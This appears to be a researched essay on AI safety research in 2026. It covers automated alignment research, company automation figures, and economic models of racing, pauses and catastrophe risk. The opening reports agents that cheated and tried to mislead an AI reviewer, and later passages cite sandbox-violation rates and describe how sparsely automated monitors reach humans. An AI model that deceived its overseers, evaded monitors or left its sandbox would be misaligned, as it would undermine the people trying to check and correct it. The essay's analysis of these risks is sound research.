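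Chen and colleagues found some dishonest behaviour, but no sign of such a plot. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and a further review confirmed that they involved cheating. Most of these agents reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating produced a result that the study reported. However, the agents did not try hard to evade detection, and a model that did would be a much tougher test.

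Finally, AI's help with safety research might come too late. Carlsmith worries that AI may be able to automate capability research well before safety research, or that companies may not invest enough in safety research. The evidence from 2026 fits the first concern, since AI seems to be speeding up work with clear measures of success but still struggles with open-ended questions.

Boaz Barak raises a related objection in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He rejects the view that current alignment is good enough to create an automated alignment researcher and let it take over. He expects AI to help with the experiments that alignment still needs, but says it won't be a "magic bullet". He also thinks people shouldn't wait for AI to solve the problem, because companies will meanwhile give AI more important work, including capability research.

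Carlsmith and Barak both want people to use AI for alignment research, and they differ mainly in how much of it they expect AI to do. If Barak is right, human researchers will remain a bottleneck, which by Amdahl's law will limit how much AI can speed up the research.

### What depends on the companies' own figures

Much of the evidence about automated research inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an *R&D Automation Index*, which measures how much of the company's research Claude does. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint, the share of Anthropic's research at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the research Anthropic measured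 was fully autonomous.

Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, such as Slack messages. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI work. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude led 26% of the tasks but people still had to wait for the rest, overall progress might be only slightly faster.

Much may have changed even without full autonomy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also warned against relying on surveys of this kind, because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from respondents.

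Anthropic's figures also show how little of this work humans can check directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human.

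METR's November study is more independent, because METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and reached its own conclusions. But Anthropic supplied the data and removed much of the detail from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports him saying that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could help others go faster. Mowshowitz notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

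Gao's argument depends on how much automation speeds up alignment compared with capabilities, and these figures don't include a speed-up for alignment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, which are mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety. It proposes that companies track automation's effects on both progress and oversight, along with measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. A company could also time similar alignment and capability projects with and without AI help. In the invented example, alignment would catch up only if its projects sped up at least 1.5 times as much as capability projects.

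## What slowing capabilities buys, with one developer and with several

If AI labour speeds up capability research more than alignment research, people can try to make up the difference by slowing capabilities. In the worked example, slowing C before the threshold could only help or change nothing, because weaker systems posed no existential danger. In models that replace the threshold with a hazard, slowing can do harm, because every month that a somewhat dangerous system runs adds some risk and delay can prolong that period.

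### The danger of running AI and the danger of improving it

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan follows one AI company through a *takeoff period*. It starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. The company divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model. (This S is not the safety range of the earlier examples.) The hazard per month is

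(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−S).

Here *h* is the *state hazard*, the danger of running a system of the current capability for a month. The *step hazard* is *k* × speed, where *k* is the danger of each unit of capability gained and speed is the units gained per month. Both *h* and *k* change as capability rises. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the whole hazard.

Slowing down spreads the same capability gains over more months. The total step hazard stays the same and the total state hazard grows, unless safety research reduces both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs ten months for its next big advance. The steps add 0.2 to the total hazard and running the systems adds 0.02 a month, so the total is 0.4, a 33% chance of catastrophe. If the company takes 20 months and learns nothing about safety, the total is 0.6, or 45%. If it instead spends the first ten of those months on safety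 research, while its current system adds only 0.005 a month, and the research halves all later hazard, the total is 0.25, or 22%.

Gan derives a rule for a short pause, after which the company resumes the path it would have followed anyway. The pause lowers the risk if

knowledge gained per month × total hazard still ahead > hazard per month of standing still.

In his numerical scenario, a one-month pause at the start adds 0.086 to knowledge, the hazard still ahead is 1.386, and the pause itself adds about 0.002 to the risk. The benefit is therefore about 50 times the added risk. This ratio falls as the company advances, and from month 15.9 of an 18-month takeoff period a pause increases the risk overall, because the current system is by then dangerous to run and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

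The result for late pauses depends on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period. This could happen, for example, if people still control the final AI and it helps align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late is useful for longer, and a late pause can be worthwhile.

Delay looks worst if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7% extends the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. Under that assumption, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that made researchers use AI models from 21 months earlier would raise it by 16.8 points, because it slows development most near the end, when each month is most dangerous.

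### How productive safety research has to be

A regulator might promise both to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a set time, so that a rival country can't take the lead. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises. Most of his figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, an 18-month takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan's ceiling is 0.049 a month for three leading companies together.

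The calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final system would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. With all computing power on safety research, one halving takes about 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay.
4. Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes.

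A company that put everything into safety for 30 months would meet this minimum but never build the final system. Gan therefore works out a policy he calls *learn-then-replay*. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then repeats its original 18-month path. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. With this policy, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. Between 0.57 and 0.69, he can't tell whether any policy would let it keep both. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

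At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with the 75% chance at full speed, but the 75% assumes the full productivity of 1. At that productivity, the policy leaves only a 2% chance, so comparing at equal productivity favours delay even more.

The 18 months, the 75% and the year of lead are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The productivity of safety research is based on another of the group's judgements, that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the productivity at which a 12-month pause would have that effect, so his scenario is no evidence that a year's delay would help that much. It shows what else would follow if it did.

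Other estimates of the starting risk are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who give misaligned AI a 25% chance of taking over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The figure of 0.57 stays the same if the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk, but a regulator who kept the ceiling unchanged would need fewer halvings.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Perhaps the nearest thing to a measurement is the fall in sandbox violations from 39% with Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2, in roughly five months. That is about 3.7 halvings, or one every 1.4 months, twice as fast as Gan's best case. But the test covered only one kind of misbehaviour, and a model that leaves its sandbox a tenth as often isn't necessarily a tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe.

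The uncertainty greatly affects how long a slowdown would have to last. Gan finds that a company that slows down whenever necessary to keep to the ceiling would need 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

### When several companies share the danger

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and a valuable prize for finishing first weakens the incentive to be safe. Economists published several more detailed models in 2026.

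*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three companies into Gan's takeoff model. A catastrophe caused by any one of them ruins all three. A company that speeds up therefore takes into account only its own third of the danger it adds, but it gets the full improvement in its chances of leading the market. Each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety and chooses how much to spend on capability research.

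| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One company restrains itself | 0.06%, and 35% at its rivals | 69 months, and about 20 at its rivals | 57% |

The common rule serves the three companies' joint interest. It leaves out what customers lose from slower progress and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. Under this rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing company would need a reduction of at least 0.083, 33 times as much.

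One company's restraint achieves only about 27% of what the common rule does, and it puts that company at a serious disadvantage because its rivals finish four years earlier. A company that restrained itself less, to 10% of its computing power, would lower the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

Gan assumed that companies would race through the takeoff period in 18 months, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model chose that speed. The model therefore can't predict how fast companies will race, but it does show how far each company's own interest can be from their shared interest. The gap is smaller if AI is less dangerous. When full speed carries a 25% risk, the common rule reduces that risk to about 4%.

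In this model, risk rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

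In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why this is rational. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well take part and hope to win. The effect of extra resources depends on the same cutoff. They always bring AGI closer, but with few firms they can also make it safer, because a firm with enough computing power can pursue both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with only a few firms.

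The two models make different predictions about how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect that if a firm credibly promises to go slower, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize for leading. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that. In his own scenario the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown by one company doesn't change the others' speed.

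Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. No company could get ahead of the others, and each would take into account all the danger its research added. In practice, companies fall well short of this. They publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When rivals can watch each other

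The companies in these models choose their speed once. Real companies can watch what their rivals do and respond, which may make restraint easier. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. The danger comes only from development, so it ends when both have stopped.

If the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. If the danger is high, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither firm then gains by pressing ahead alone. Statements by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Davos in January 2026 fit this second case. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined in, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei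 agreed. But they give up nothing by saying this as long as nobody expects the competitors to join.

If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, they never race forever, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If the news arrives after a long delay, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first loses ground without ending the danger. Doubts about whether the rival would ever stop make the problem worse. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops. In one of their numerical examples, news of a stop takes twice as long to arrive, on average, as a disaster. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational, rather than of this type, below about 9%, both always race forever. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race forever. Above 17%, two rational firms are unlikely to race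 forever.

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. It gives a firm more reason to stop first, because its rival will soon notice and follow, but it also gives each firm more reason to wait until it has seen the other stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, comes closest to the race model. In it, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed, *g*, and each of two firms can advance at any speed up to 1. As in the keeping-pace condition, there is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. If the leading firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard that would end all their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own progress at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

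If the hazard above the safety threshold is constant, two comparisons decide what happens:

- Two firms that slow down together each give up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). Pacing can last if the hazard is at least that high.
- A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard is higher than that, even a firm with a racing rival gains by slowing down, so mutual racing can't last.

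When the hazard is between the two values, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing. If α = 2, β = 1 and the safety threshold rises at half the top speed, pacing is possible from a hazard of 0.5, and racing is possible up to a hazard of 1. If the threshold rises at 0.9 of the top speed, these values fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore helps in a way that the race model leaves out, by reducing what a firm gives up when it has to wait for safety.

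This result is encouraging because it needs no government intervention, but it depends on the two firms agreeing about the danger and seeing each other's progress. If each firm shows its models only some time after building them, a firm that breaks the agreed pace can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of danger, pacing then continues only if the delay is short. A firm that thinks the danger is low will race even if its rival thinks it is high.

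*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can although they expect to lose money, and finds that even an existential risk doesn't deter them. In its model, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a leader's profits grow only while it keeps advancing, and its rival can always catch up. Whether fear of catastrophe restrains developers therefore depends a good deal on whether they believe the first to finish wins everything.

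### Whether a slowdown would be worth its price

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest, and that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits people hope to get from racing, at a much smaller risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which shares two authors with that paper, points out that at most one country can win a race, and that it might not be the United States. Fear that the other side was about to gain a decisive lead could start a war, especially if both sides had handed military decisions to AI. Both sides could also lose control of the AI they built.

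Carlsmith asks for less. He wants restraint as a backup for when safety research doesn't keep up, and he doubts that people will manage much of it.

The usual objection to slowing down, as *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* sums it up, is that if we don't build it, they will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, and fears for the survival of the free world if China gets it first. Rendall and colleagues answer that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to start. That is a reason to begin with cooperation, though China's intentions could change faster than American companies could catch up.

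Fear of rivals limits how long one country can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead at four to eight months, or about a year if the leader stops completely. In Gan's model, the three companies' best common rule requires 51 months of delay and lowers the risk to 6%. A delay of 12 months lowers it only to 47%. One country could therefore get part of the benefit alone, but it would need its rivals' agreement for the rest.

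A second worry is that companies and governments would waste the time. Gan's two papers use the same takeoff model, so one can compare several ways of spending a delay of 12 months, all at the productivity he assumes:

| How companies spend the year | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| They slow capability research throughout and give the freed computing power to customers | 47% |
| They stop capability research for the first 12 months and leave safety research at its usual 5% | 40% |
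| They stop for 12 months and move the freed computing power to safety research | 15% |
| They stop for 12 months, put everything into safety, and later add all spare computing power | 2% |

In the last three cases, companies resume the original path after the pause. The delay is equally long in every row, but the risk varies more than twentyfold depending on how companies use the delay. If a law only set a date, most of the benefit would depend on companies' goodwill. A law that required safety research would have to define it, and Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research.

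The third worry is that unused computing power would allow a sudden jump once the pause ended. In this model, the jump can reduce risk. If a company pauses for 12 months at the start and learns nothing, waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard. The company then has four times as much computing power as before, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster passage removes.

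However, this assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or half a year. If people need time to notice trouble, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, a fast jump is more dangerous than a slow one, and a pause could backfire by letting companies store up computing power for such a jump. Learn-then-replay avoids the jump because the company also limits its capability research after the pause. The AI Futures Project warns about a scenario without such limits, in which an international agreement ends and companies use all their idle computing power at once.

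Bostrom returned to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). According to Gan, he too weighs the safety gained during a delay against the danger of waiting, and he lists stored computing power among the ways a pause can go wrong. He also finds that a later pause can be worth more than an early one, if stronger models make safety research more productive. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety:

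| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff period | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

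Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value, and even then by just three points. Whether early knowledge keeps its value makes a much larger difference. If today's methods will be of little use for dangerous systems, as the late view of alignment research holds, any 12-month pause lowers the risk less.

### The pauses of 2026

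In 2026, OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's trial 14-day wait between models is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

Gan's formula can roughly estimate the effect of such pauses. If all three companies in his model stopped capability research for six weeks at the start of the takeoff period and then resumed the same path, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 70%, or to about 65% if they moved the freed computing power to safety. If only one company paused and the others did not react, the probability would fall to between 72% and 74%. The real pauses covered only part of each company's work, so they probably reduced the risk by less, even under Gan's assumptions.

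Faster progress can also cancel a pause quickly. At the doubled speed METR estimated for Anthropic, a company that stops all capability work for six weeks needs only six more weeks to reach the point where its old pace would have taken it.

The pauses count against the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma, because OpenAI stopped some training without an agreement, after an incident that had made its own systems look more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's second model would predict this, since a higher hazard makes restraint more attractive. But OpenAI also had a practical reason to stop, since it had to repair its safeguards before it could safely continue. And both companies' pauses were too short for either to lose its place in the race.

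Rivals also had little means of checking what happened during a pause. Each company announced its own pause and decided when to end it. A competitor that wanted to pause in response would have had to take the company's word about what was going on inside. The permanent access that Amodei has promised outside evaluators could help, provided that the evaluators may tell other companies what they see.

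President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the first joint commitment of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. It asks each company for internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects companies to race as fast as before. If audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, his model puts the risk at 54% instead of 75%. The companies would lose part of the gain by racing faster, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, the risk in the model would be about 4%.
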